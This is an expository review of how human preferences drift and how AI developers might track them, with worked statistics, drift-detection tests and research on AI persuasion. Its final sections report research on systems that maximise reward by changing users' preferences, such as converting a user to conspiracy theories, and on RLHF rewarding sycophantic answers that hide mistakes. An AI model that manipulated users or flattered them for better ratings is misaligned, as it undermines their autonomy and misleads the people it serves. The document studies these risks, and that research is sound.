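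The best evidence of real change is that prediction errors grew with time. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones. In the least stable group, the error rate rose with the number of choices since training. The rise was significant for models trained on the first, third or fourth session, and just short of significance for the second. Constant noise would raise the error rate but wouldn't make it grow over time. Models fitted to different sessions also agreed less when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was only −0.12.

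Fatigue could produce the same pattern if people answered more carelessly as the study went on. It could also explain why some relied on fewer features, although they may instead have worked out which ones they cared about. Their choices alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The study also covered days rather than years. Its participants were lay people who knew that nobody would receive a kidney, so doctors who make such decisions may be more consistent.

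### How often raters disagree with themselves

Repeated ratings of AI answers are rare, and the results depend heavily on the task. *Consistency is Key* (2025) found that people labelling texts gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four tasks. Its review of earlier research found that studies often report how much different people agree, but seldom how consistent each person is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people made the same choice again only about two thirds of the time, so the researchers tested their models only on strong preferences. This removes noise, but it would also remove early signs of drift, because someone who gradually comes to prefer B to A is likely to have only a slight preference along the way.

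Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot answers, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of pairs. One person rated the same greeting from a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. It's unlikely that their taste in greetings had changed that much.

In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests were. Scores differed by more than 30 points for 17% of pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. One person gave the maximum score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to another version of it.

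Some tasks produce much steadier judgments. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two AI answers on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a substantial delay and in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. Yet different people agreed only weakly about overall similarity. So disagreement between raters doesn't show that any of them is unreliable.

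*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which asks people how a robot should act in everyday scenes, checks the quality of its data by having every participant judge the same 20 scenes twice and counting how many choices stay the same. Someone with unusual but consistent views passes this test, whereas a check against the majority might have excluded them.

### How much weight a new answer deserves

A learner that receives a surprising answer has to decide how far to believe it. The best response depends on the ratio of drift to noise. Suppose a preference can be expressed as a number, such as an ideal answer length, and takes a random step of variance $q$ between one answer and the next. Each answer reports the preference with added noise of variance $r$. The learner keeps an estimate $m$ and moves it a fraction $K$ of the way towards each new answer $y_t$:

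$$m_t = m_{t-1} + K(y_t - m_{t-1})$$

Let $e$ be the variance of the learner's error after the previous answer. The preference then takes another step, which raises the variance to $e + q$. The update keeps a share $1-K$ of that error and brings in a share $K$ of the new noise, so the variance becomes

$$(1-K)^2(e+q) + K^2 r$$

This is smallest when $K = (e+q)/(e+q+r)$, and the variance is then $Kr$. After many answers the variance settles down, so $e = Kr$ as well. Substituting this into the formula for $K$ and writing $\lambda$ for $q/r$ gives $K^2 = \lambda(1-K)$, and therefore

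$$K = \frac{\sqrt{\lambda^2 + 4\lambda} - \lambda}{2}$$

This is the long-run form of the Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for tracking a moving quantity through noisy readings. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, so that noise has 100 times the variance of a step, each new answer should get a weight of about 0.10. If the two variances are equal, $\lambda$ is 1 and the weight is 0.62. When $\lambda$ is small, the weight is close to $\sqrt{\lambda}$, so making $\lambda$ 100 times smaller makes the weight only about 10 times smaller.

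Each new answer multiplies the weight of older answers by $1-K$, so $1-K$ is a discount factor. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an answer loses half its weight after about seven more answers. The NS-DPO experiments used a discount factor of 0.95, which would be ideal in this simple model if the noise had 380 times the variance of a step.

If dispositions are settled, $q$ is zero and no constant weight is ideal. The learner should then average all the answers equally, so the tenth answer gets a weight of one tenth when it arrives and the hundredth gets one hundredth.

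The same formula works for a group's average opinion, and surveying more people reduces the noise. Suppose support for something is near 50% and typically moves by one percentage point between surveys. With 100 people per survey, the newest result should get a weight of about 0.18, and the estimate is typically off by 2.1 points. With 1,000 people, the weight rises to 0.46 and the error falls to 1.1 points.

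### Mistaking noise for drift, and drift for noise

The table shows the typical error for different weights after the learner has seen many answers. An error of 1 is as large as the noise in a single answer.

| True situation | Weight 1 (copy the last answer) | Weight 0.62 | Weight 0.095 | Equal weight for all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.22 | Shrinks towards 0 |
| $\lambda = 0.01$ | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.31 | Grows without limit |
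| $\lambda = 1$ | 1.0 | 0.79 | 2.1 | Grows without limit |

A learner that mistakes noise for drift reacts too strongly. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and a weight of 0.62, its error is about twice as large as necessary. A personal assistant that made this mistake would respond to careless clicks with style changes its user never asked for.

A learner that mistakes drift for noise falls behind the person's current preferences. With $\lambda = 1$, a learner that gives each new answer a weight of 0.095 would do better to copy the last answer. After a sudden change of preference, it needs about 23 answers to close 90% of the gap, while a learner with a weight of 0.62 needs three. Giving all answers equal weight is the most dangerous choice in the long run, because the learner almost stops responding to new ones.

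To choose the weight, a developer has to estimate $q$ and $r$. Two answers separated by $k$ steps differ because of the noise in both and the drift in between:

$$E\left[(y_{t+k} - y_t)^2\right] = 2r + kq$$

Differences between answers given close together therefore measure the noise, and any further increase over time measures the drift. The three-wave test relies on the same idea, because if people's dispositions are settled, their first and third answers differ no more than their first and second. The kidney study repeated cases both within a session and across sessions, so its design would also allow this comparison, but the 6 to 20% figures combine the two.

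The estimate takes a lot of data. Suppose people score an answer out of 100, and two scores from the same day typically differ by 14 points, while scores a month apart differ by 15. Then $r$ is 98 and $q$ is 29, and a learner that asks once a month should give each new score a weight of 0.42. If scores a month apart also differed by 14, $q$ would be zero and the learner should average all the scores. To tell 14 from 15 reliably, a developer would need roughly 800 same-day pairs of scores and 800 pairs taken a month apart.

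Hardly anyone will rate the same items that often, so developers would have to combine data from many people. The resulting weight suits the average person, but the groups in the kidney study suggest that people differ a great deal in how much they waver. Developers will also underestimate the noise if people remember a score from an hour ago and repeat it, and will then mistake the noise they missed for drift.

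Noise can also push answers in one direction, and averaging does not remove that bias. In PluriHarms, raters who were more inconsistent than the median gave harm scores 13 points lower on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues left out highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of requests. Some of this may come from the scale, since people who rate almost everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent.

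Removing inconsistent raters is risky when preferences drift, because someone who has changed their mind between two sessions fails the same test as someone who wasn't paying attention. Repeating some questions within a session is a safer check, since few people change their minds in 20 minutes.

Even a perfectly tuned filter only separates lasting changes from temporary ones. If tired participants begin to ignore half of a patient's features and never consider them again, the filter will treat this as drift, just as if they had decided on reflection that those features shouldn't count. Keswani and colleagues suggest collecting people's reasons along with their choices and pointing out any contradictions to them. A developer could then ask which answer they stand by.

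## How often would a deployed system need fresh feedback?

A developer can use estimates of drift and noise to work out roughly how long a system can go without new feedback. The illustrative calculation below concerns one yes-or-no question, such as whether an assistant should share its opinion when a user asks for it. It assumes that the developer surveyed 1,000 people before training the system and has changed nothing since.

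### A worked example

The error is the gap between the share of people who said yes in the survey and the share who would say yes today. It is at most about

$$\text{error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} + v a$$

where $p$ is the true share at the time of the survey, $n$ is the number of people in it, $v$ is the drift per year and $a$ is the survey's age in years. With opinion near 50% and 1,000 people, the first term is 1.6 percentage points. At 1 point a year, about the average for steady trends in the General Social Survey, drift takes 19 months to add as much error again. The sum is slightly pessimistic, because the two errors can cancel. A survey that happened to overstate support becomes more accurate if support then rises.

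| Change in opinion | Error after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point a year | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 points a year | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 7 points a year | 5.1 | 8.6 | 15.6 |
| Jump of 23 points soon after training | 24.6 | 24.6 | 24.6 |

Slow drift is also hard to detect. With 1,000 people in each survey, a change has to reach about 4.4 points to be distinguishable from chance. That takes over four years at 1 point a year and about two years at 2 points a year. The developer still has only a 50% chance of detecting a change of that size, because sampling error will make half of all such changes look smaller than they are. An 80% chance requires a change of 6.3 points.

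Larger surveys can detect smaller changes, down to about 1.4 points with 10,000 people in each. But a change that small seldom matters. If the developer sets the system's default to the majority view, a drift of 1.4 points makes that default wrong only on questions where opinion was already almost evenly split.

Most models don't stay in service long enough to drift much further than this. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists eight models the company retired in 2026. Judging by the dates in their names, six had been in use for 12 to 16 months and the other two for about two years. At 1 point a year, 16 months of drift adds 1.3 points, which is less than the sampling error in the original survey.

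How well a system matches current preferences depends on the age of its feedback, not the age of the model. A developer who trains a new model on old comparisons releases a system that is already out of date. Replacing models every year keeps up with slow drift only if the developer also collects new feedback.

Abrupt shifts are easy to detect but do much more harm than gradual ones while they go unnoticed. Finnish support for joining NATO rose by 23 points in three months in 2022, and any ordinary survey would have shown it. A developer who ran one survey a year would discover such a shift six months late on average.

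### Detecting a sudden change

A developer who receives answers continuously doesn't have to wait for the next survey. The cumulative-sum test, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, updates a running total after every answer. The developer first chooses an old level of support and a new level worth detecting. If $P_0(y_t)$ is the probability of answer $y_t$ at the old level and $P_1(y_t)$ its probability at the new one, the total is

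$$S_t = \max\left\{0,\ S_{t-1} + \log \frac{P_1(y_t)}{P_0(y_t)}\right\}$$

Suppose the old level is 50% and the new one 60%. Each yes then adds $\log(0.6/0.5)$, or 0.18, and each no subtracts 0.22. While support stays at 50%, the total keeps falling back to zero. Without the floor at zero, the total would keep sinking during a long period without change, and after a real change it would first have to climb back to zero. Once support reaches 60%, the total rises by an average of 0.0201 per answer.

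The developer raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold $h$. On average, at least $e^h$ answers pass between false alarms, so a threshold of 13.8 allows at most one false alarm per million answers. After a real jump to 60%, the total takes about $13.8/0.0201$, or 690, answers to reach the threshold.

A lower threshold triggers alarms sooner but causes more false alarms. The table shows the approximate delay for jumps of different sizes, with the test tuned to each size.

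| Support jumps from 50% to | One false alarm per 1,000 answers | One false alarm per million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 34,500 answers | 69,000 answers |
| 55% | 1,380 | 2,760 |
| 60% | 340 | 690 |
| 70% | 84 | 170 |

Halving the detection delay makes false alarms a thousand times more frequent, and a jump half as large takes about four times as long to detect. With 1,000 answers a day, the developer would notice a jump to 60% within a day and have a false alarm less than once every two and a half years. But a developer who monitored 1,000 questions, with 1,000 answers a day to each, would have about one false alarm a day.

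The test is poor at detecting gradual drift. If the developer has tuned it for a jump from 50% to 60%, the total tends to fall whenever support is below 55%. If support rose from 50% by 1 percentage point a year, the total would begin to climb steadily only after five years.

After an alarm, the developer can estimate when opinion changed by finding the last time the total was zero. When retraining the system, the developer can then discard or discount feedback from before that date. To detect a fall in support as well as a rise, the developer needs a second total.

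This requires repeatedly asking comparable people the same question in the same words. The earlier estimate of support must also be accurate. If a survey put support at 50% when it was really 51.6%, an ordinary sampling error for 1,000 people, the guarantee weakens from one false alarm per million answers to about one per 12,000.

Ordinary user ratings don't meet these conditions, because the answers people are rating change too. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant that kept the model's name and was partly meant to reduce the number of overly long responses. Fewer complaints about length after that date would not be evidence that preferences had drifted.

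### Do language models lag behind the public?

The worked example assumes that the system was up to date when its training ended. That may be too optimistic, since language models also learn from text that people wrote many years ago.

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 40 countries. It asked each model to estimate what share of a country's people would choose each answer to questions from the World Values Survey, then combined the estimates into a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. When the prompt named no year, the survey that best matched a model's estimates was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the country's latest one.

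Part of this lag may be ordinary inaccuracy. Errors in a model's answers can make an older survey the best match, and there is no survey after the latest one for them to match instead. Averaged over all countries, each model was closest to the latest survey. But most of these latest surveys date from 2017 to 2023, so even a model that matched them perfectly could be out of date in 2026.

*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with surveys from 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. For each model, it excluded the quarter of cases in which the model's answers fitted no survey year well. When the prompt gave no date, the newest survey was the best match in 46 to 48% of the remaining cases. This is weaker evidence of a lag than it sounds, because if a country had answered a question in three different years, random matching would pick the newest only a third of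 the time.

There is better evidence that models underestimate change. Saha and colleagues asked each model about the same question in an older and a newer year, which gave 10,360 pairs. Where opinion had clearly moved, both of a model's answers were closer to the same year's survey in 80 to 87% of pairs. The models reproduced a smaller proportion of larger changes.

Daryani and colleagues likewise found that in the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the typical model captured only about half to two thirds of the movement. Models did worse on the six countries that had turned back towards their earlier values, reproducing both the turn and at least half of the distance in only four of the 24 combinations of country and model. Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt made almost no difference.

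Changes in experts' opinions are no easier for models to track. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts in Security* (2026) compared models' simulated answers with several years of a survey of computer security staff. Agreement was weak every year, and no model meaningfully tracked how the survey answers changed.

An earlier study, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025), seems to show the opposite. It found that models agreed most with the latest round of the World Values Survey. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because present-day people supply the training feedback. But according to Daryani and colleagues, the comparison covered only five countries, all of which the models already matched well. The results are also compatible, since a model can be closest to the latest survey on average and still lag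 in many countries.

These studies test how well models describe public opinion. *Think Again!* (2025) instead asked models for their own opinions and found that newer models leaned more strongly and consistently towards progressive and collectivist views. It didn't compare the models' answers with people's, so it can't show whether the models were following the public or moving away from it.

No one has yet directly measured whether assistants behave in ways that users have stopped wanting. If their behaviour lagged behind users' preferences by 4.5 to 7 years, drift of 1 point a year would produce an error of 4.5 to 7 points. That is several times the 1.3 points from keeping a model in service for 16 months, so a developer would gain more from newer training data than from more frequent releases.

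### How developers revise their rules

Developers also write documents describing how their models should behave, and they can revise these without collecting new comparisons. Anthropic has trained models on written principles since 2023, and *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) announced a replacement for the company's earlier list. The new document gives reasons for its guidance, and Anthropic uses it to generate training data and rank possible responses. The company calls it a "living document" and expects to revise it.

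OpenAI published the first version of its rules, the Model Spec, in 2024 and a second in February 2025, and has made further revisions since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 18, 2026 revision clarified how models should interact with teenagers and respond to false premises, and removed guidance for older models that didn't reason before answering.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists four usual causes of such revisions: public feedback, problems that staff notice, changes in safety policy, and new capabilities or products. Preference drift doesn't seem to be the main cause. Public feedback can reveal drift, but people who write to a company are not a representative sample.

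Revising OpenAI's Model Spec doesn't immediately change its models. OpenAI tries to keep the document up to three months ahead of their current behavior, and acknowledges that training may lag behind updates. Some changes in taste need no revision because users can override many of the defaults, for example by asking for a blunter tone. Drift matters more for rules that users can't override, and for people who never change a default.

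The best-documented attempt to include the public is OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four answers to each. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals and rejected or postponed others.

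OpenAI ran this exercise once, and writes that its methods don't yet capture how principles shift over time. Repeating it with the same prompts and similar participants would start to measure such shifts. A sample of 1,000 could reveal a large shift, but each participant saw at most 20 prompts, so the number who judged any one topic may be much smaller.

Anthropic has relied more on conversation, asking outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments on the constitution. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) reports discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which may influence later versions of the constitution. Such discussions can bring up arguments that a survey would miss, but they can't measure how fast opinion is changing. An article in Lawfare says it is not yet clear whether outsiders who examine the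 constitution will have any real authority to change it.

### The costs of updating often

If fresh feedback is useful, it may seem best to update as often as possible. But more frequent updates leave less data for each one. Suppose a developer receives $N$ answers a year to a question and updates the model every $a$ years, using only the answers since the last update. Each update then rests on $Na$ answers. They are $a/2$ years old on average when the developer updates the model, and $a$ years old on average over the time the model is in use. With opinion near 50%, the average error in percentage points is therefore about

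$$\frac{50}{\sqrt{Na}} + v a$$

This is the restart calculation in another form, and the error is smallest at $a = (25/(v\sqrt{N}))^{2/3}$. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers a year and drift of 1 point a year.

| Time between updates | Answers per update | Error from sampling | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 83 | 5.5 | 0.1 | 5.6 |
| 10 months | 833 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
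| 5 years | 5,000 | 0.7 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

The best interval is about ten months, and monthly updates are almost as bad as one every five years. If opinion moved by 20 points a year, the best interval would be about six weeks, though the error would still be about 7 points. With a million answers a year and drift of 1 point, monthly updates would be best. Discounting old answers instead of discarding them reduces the trade-off but doesn't remove it.

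A developer who updates too often also reacts to sampling noise. Suppose 52% of people steadily prefer short answers, and each month the developer sets the default by the majority among 83 new responses. The sample majority will differ from the true majority about 36% of the time, so the default will switch in nearly half of all updates, even though nobody has changed their mind.

Retraining carries its own risks. A model may forget abilities that people still want, and OpenAI notes that training can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts the Model Spec. When the update is a new model, customers have to retest their applications and move them to it. Anthropic gives them at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and acknowledges that researchers can no longer study the model after that.

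Short windows also make it easier for organised campaigns to shift the result. If 1,000 users are evenly split and 100 activists add the same answer, the result moves from 50% to 54.5%. The same 100 answers would move an evenly split sample of 12,000 to only 50.4%. Activists could also trigger false alarms. In the cumulative-sum test for a jump from 50% to 60%, 76 yes answers in a row are enough to reach the threshold of 13.8.

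Much of this risk comes from letting people choose whether to give feedback. If the developer picks users at random and most of them reply, a campaign has to control about 9% of all users to move the result by 4.5 points.

A developer can also ask for feedback often without retraining every time. With 1,000 answers a month to the same question, the cumulative-sum test would detect a jump from 50% to 60% in about three weeks. The developer could then ask a new random sample of 1,000 people the same question before changing the model. A real 10-point jump would almost certainly show up again, but a jump caused by a campaign among volunteers probably would not.

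## What if the system changes the preferences it follows, and which changes should it follow?

The methods described so far assume that preferences change independently of the AI system. But people who talk to the system every day may change their minds because of what it tells them. Dynamic regret takes what people want in each round as given, so a system can lower its regret by changing what people want instead of changing its answers.

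In the earlier example, the public's wishes depend on a coin flip before each round, and every learner's regret averages 500 over 1,000 rounds. If 20 rounds of answer A in a row leave people wanting only A, a system that always gives A has a regret of about 10 from the first 20 rounds and none after that. Measured by regret, it does 50 times better than any learner that leaves people's tastes alone.

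### Policy regret

Dynamic regret also leaves out the damage from a system's earlier choices. Suppose a news app can show plain or sensational headlines. A plain headline is a little dull and adds 0.2 to the loss in that round. A sensational one adds nothing in that round, but it reduces trust in the app, which adds 0.6 to the loss in the next round, whatever the app shows then. The table gives averages per round, excluding the first and last rounds.

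| Headlines | Loss | Dynamic regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always plain | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always sensational | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

The sensational app has three times the loss but no dynamic regret, because in each round it has already lost readers' trust, so another sensational headline is the best choice.

Policy regret, which Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, defined, instead compares the app with one that had behaved differently from the start. Let the loss $\ell_t(x_1, \ldots, x_t)$ depend on all the choices so far. The two measures are then

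$$R^{\text{dynamic}}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(x_1, \ldots, x_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \min_{u}\, \ell_t(x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}, u)$$

$$R^{\text{policy}}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(x_1, \ldots, x_t) - \min_{y_1, \ldots, y_T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(y_1, \ldots, y_t)$$

In the simplest version of policy regret, the sequence $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ repeats a single choice. Arora and colleagues point out that the usual kind of regret describes an impossible situation, in which the learner made different choices but people still reacted to its original ones. A learner can also game the usual measure if some choice makes every option equally bad in the next round, because its regret will stop growing if it keeps repeating that choice.

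Policy regret is much harder to keep low. Suppose one of two possible first answers would permanently offend a user. If the learner gives that answer, every later answer has a loss of 1. Otherwise, every later answer has a loss of 0. The learner doesn't know which answer is offensive, and it may be the one the learner is more likely to give. In that case, its expected policy regret is at least about 0.5 per round, while its ordinary regret is zero because all answers have the same loss after the first round. Arora and colleagues use this argument to prove that no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against people who never forget.

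If people react only to the last $m$ choices, a guarantee is possible. The learner keeps each choice for a block of $\tau$ rounds, then passes the average loss to an ordinary algorithm as if it came from a single round. Earlier choices affect only the first $m$ rounds of each block. If the ordinary algorithm's regret over $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$, policy regret against the best fixed choice is at most

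$$\tau R\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau$$

With two options, a memory of ten rounds and a million rounds in total, the best block length for a standard bandit algorithm is about 350 rounds. The bound is then about 9% per round, compared with 0.3% for the same algorithm's ordinary regret. A similar bound holds against sequences that switch a limited number of times, so the method can handle some drift.

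The block has to be longer than people's memory of the previous version. If users take a month to lose trust in a flattering assistant, a developer who tests each version for a week will mostly measure how users felt about the version before it.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) showed that keeping either ordinary regret or policy regret low can force the other to grow in proportion to $T$. This happens with the headlines, because the app has to show mostly sensational ones to keep ordinary regret low and mostly plain ones to keep policy regret low. The conflict disappears if the people on the other side are also learning and pursuing their own interests, and their behaviour changes only slightly when the last few rounds go differently. Nobody has shown that chatbot users behave like this.

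Policy regret solves the headline problem but not the coin-flip problem. In the coin-flip problem, the best sequence is to give answer A until people want nothing else, so policy regret penalizes a system that doesn't influence them. Both measures use people's judgments at the time, which the system may already have changed. We can object to that influence only if we judge it by some other preferences.

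### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model in which one can ask whose preferences those should be. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of a system that acts step by step. In each step the system takes an action $a$ in a state $s$ of the world, which leads to a new state and a reward. The extended model adds the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects the person's judgment. Every $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the system's actions can change $\theta$ as well as $s$:

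$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob doesn't want to see them and would give the first one a reward of −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he gives each further one a reward of 100. If the system stops showing them, he goes back to his old views. The table shows the total reward over ten steps, assuming that doing nothing earns zero.

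| Whose judgment counts | Show them every time | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each step | 800 | 0 |
| Bob at the start | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob at the end | 1,000 | 0 |

A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each step will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. In general, if influence costs $c$ once and gains $g$ in every later step, it pays over any horizon $H$ with

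$$H > 1 + \frac{c}{g}$$

Over a long enough horizon, the later reward outweighs Bob's dislike of the first video, however strong it is. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for two sets of preferences, where the change from one to the other is permanent and the average reward is higher afterwards. They argue that recommender systems trained by trial and error to maximise clicks already have roughly this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

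Shortening the system's planning horizon rules out influence that takes many steps or brings reward only later, but it isn't a reliable fix. A system that looks only one step ahead will always choose the sensational headline. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

If the system records Bob's preferences at the start and ignores any later change, it gains nothing by altering them. This works if Bob starts out sceptical of conspiracy theories. But if he believes them when the developer collects his feedback, the system will keep showing him videos about them, although he would lose interest if left alone. If he becomes sceptical by chance, the system will persuade him to believe them again. Retraining may not help, because Bob will tell the developer that he likes the videos. Carroll and colleagues call this reward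 lock-in.

A system that follows a person's original preferences can also push them into a life they come to dislike. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he never gets round to it. An assistant that follows this preference will talk him into becoming one. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and receives a reward of −10 at every step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have wanted it to.

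### Eight ways to define success

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose judgment they use.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Rewards influence that makes people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores everything earlier selves objected to |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks preferences in, and may make later selves miserable |
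| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Can't help people improve on that path |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system mustn't alter how preferences evolve | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all future steps | Permits clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose it |
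| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often allows only inaction |

Three of these objectives try to avoid choosing which version of the person to follow by comparing against a world without the system. The natural shifts objective still fails in Derek's case. Without the system, he would keep his ambition but never act on it, so the system would use that ambition as its standard and push him into poetry. The constrained version forbids such influence, but in most of the examples the only policy it permits is to do nothing.

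ParetoUD allows the system to influence a person's preferences only if every self the person could become is at least as well off, by its own standards, as if the system did nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, the system picks one that can't be improved for one self without harming another. A maths tutor might pass, if the pupil is glad of the lessons before, during and after them. In Bob's case only inaction passes, because his sceptical self objects to every video. Each of the other seven objectives can produce a system that at least one self would rather not have had.

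Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be useful. Their evidence is a set of small examples that prove each objective can fail but don't show how often it would. The researchers also assume that doing nothing is a well-defined option, which is doubtful for an assistant that someone has just asked a question. On the other hand, they make the problem easier than it is in reality by assuming that everyone's preferences, and how they would change, are known in advance.

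A cleverer formula probably wouldn't help, because the numbers don't contain enough information. Suppose the system offers Bob piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories. He hates the first one but comes to love them. Many people would approve of this influence, although the rewards are still −100 and 100. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of what is optimal.

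### How much do conversations with AI change people's minds?

Real people change less than Bob, who converts in one step, but several large experiments have found clear effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in Britain each talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on a political issue. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o, moved people by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

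The same study shows how easily a developer can train a model to influence people. The researchers built a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to pick which of at least 12 candidate replies a small open model would send. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point.

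Most of the persuasive effect fades within months. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with champion debaters, professional fundraisers and other human persuaders, and contacted the participants again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Both figures for the AI come from the same conversations, so participants dropping out can't explain the decline.

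The small part of the effect that lasts may matter more than the large part that fades. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months, but 14% of the AI's effect remained, so some of the change seems durable. It is unknown whether further conversations would each add another 1.9 points or almost nothing.

Effects on voters are smaller. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment before the 2024 US presidential election in which supporters of Kamala Harris moved almost 4 points towards Donald Trump after about six minutes with a pro-Trump chatbot. Trump supporters moved 2.3 points the other way. About a third of the effect persisted after a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them,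 so the effect could differ when people don't expect persuasion.

Chatbots can also shift moral judgments, though the evidence is weaker. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. When a chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from about 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one that avoided moral topics. However, the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way by chance when people repeat them. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out this explanation, but a larger study with randomly chosen directions would be more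 convincing.

What people say can also be a poor guide to what they will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that changed behaviour most, so a developer who monitors only opinions could miss an AI's influence on what people do.

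In all these experiments, researchers told the models to persuade people. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, studied something closer to ordinary use. With OpenAI's help, they had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned the topics. The table shows the share of each group that would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI.

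| Assigned topics | Before | After 28 days | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 |

The share who would choose a human fell by 10 points in the first group and hardly changed in the last. Nobody had told ChatGPT to promote itself, so using a system can be enough to increase demand for it. A developer who tracked preferences would see users asking for more personal conversations, provide them, and increase the demand further.

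This change may come from learning rather than manipulation. In the short experiments in the same paper, people rated AI as more supportive after five minutes with it than they had expected to. They had the same chance to learn about humans, but only from strangers whom the researchers had asked to be supportive, not from friends. The 28-day study ended with the last survey, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

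Ordinary training may reward a system for influencing people even if no developer wants it to. Carroll and colleagues suggest that RLHF resembles the final-reward objective, because people judge an answer after they have read it. An answer that flatters them or hides its mistakes can then earn a better rating than a more honest one. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people prefer and trust models that agree with them, even though the agreement can impair their judgment. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews evidence that agreeable models made people's attitudes more extreme and certain, while users rated the answers more highly and were more willing to come back. Developers who train on such ratings may produce systems that change people in this way.

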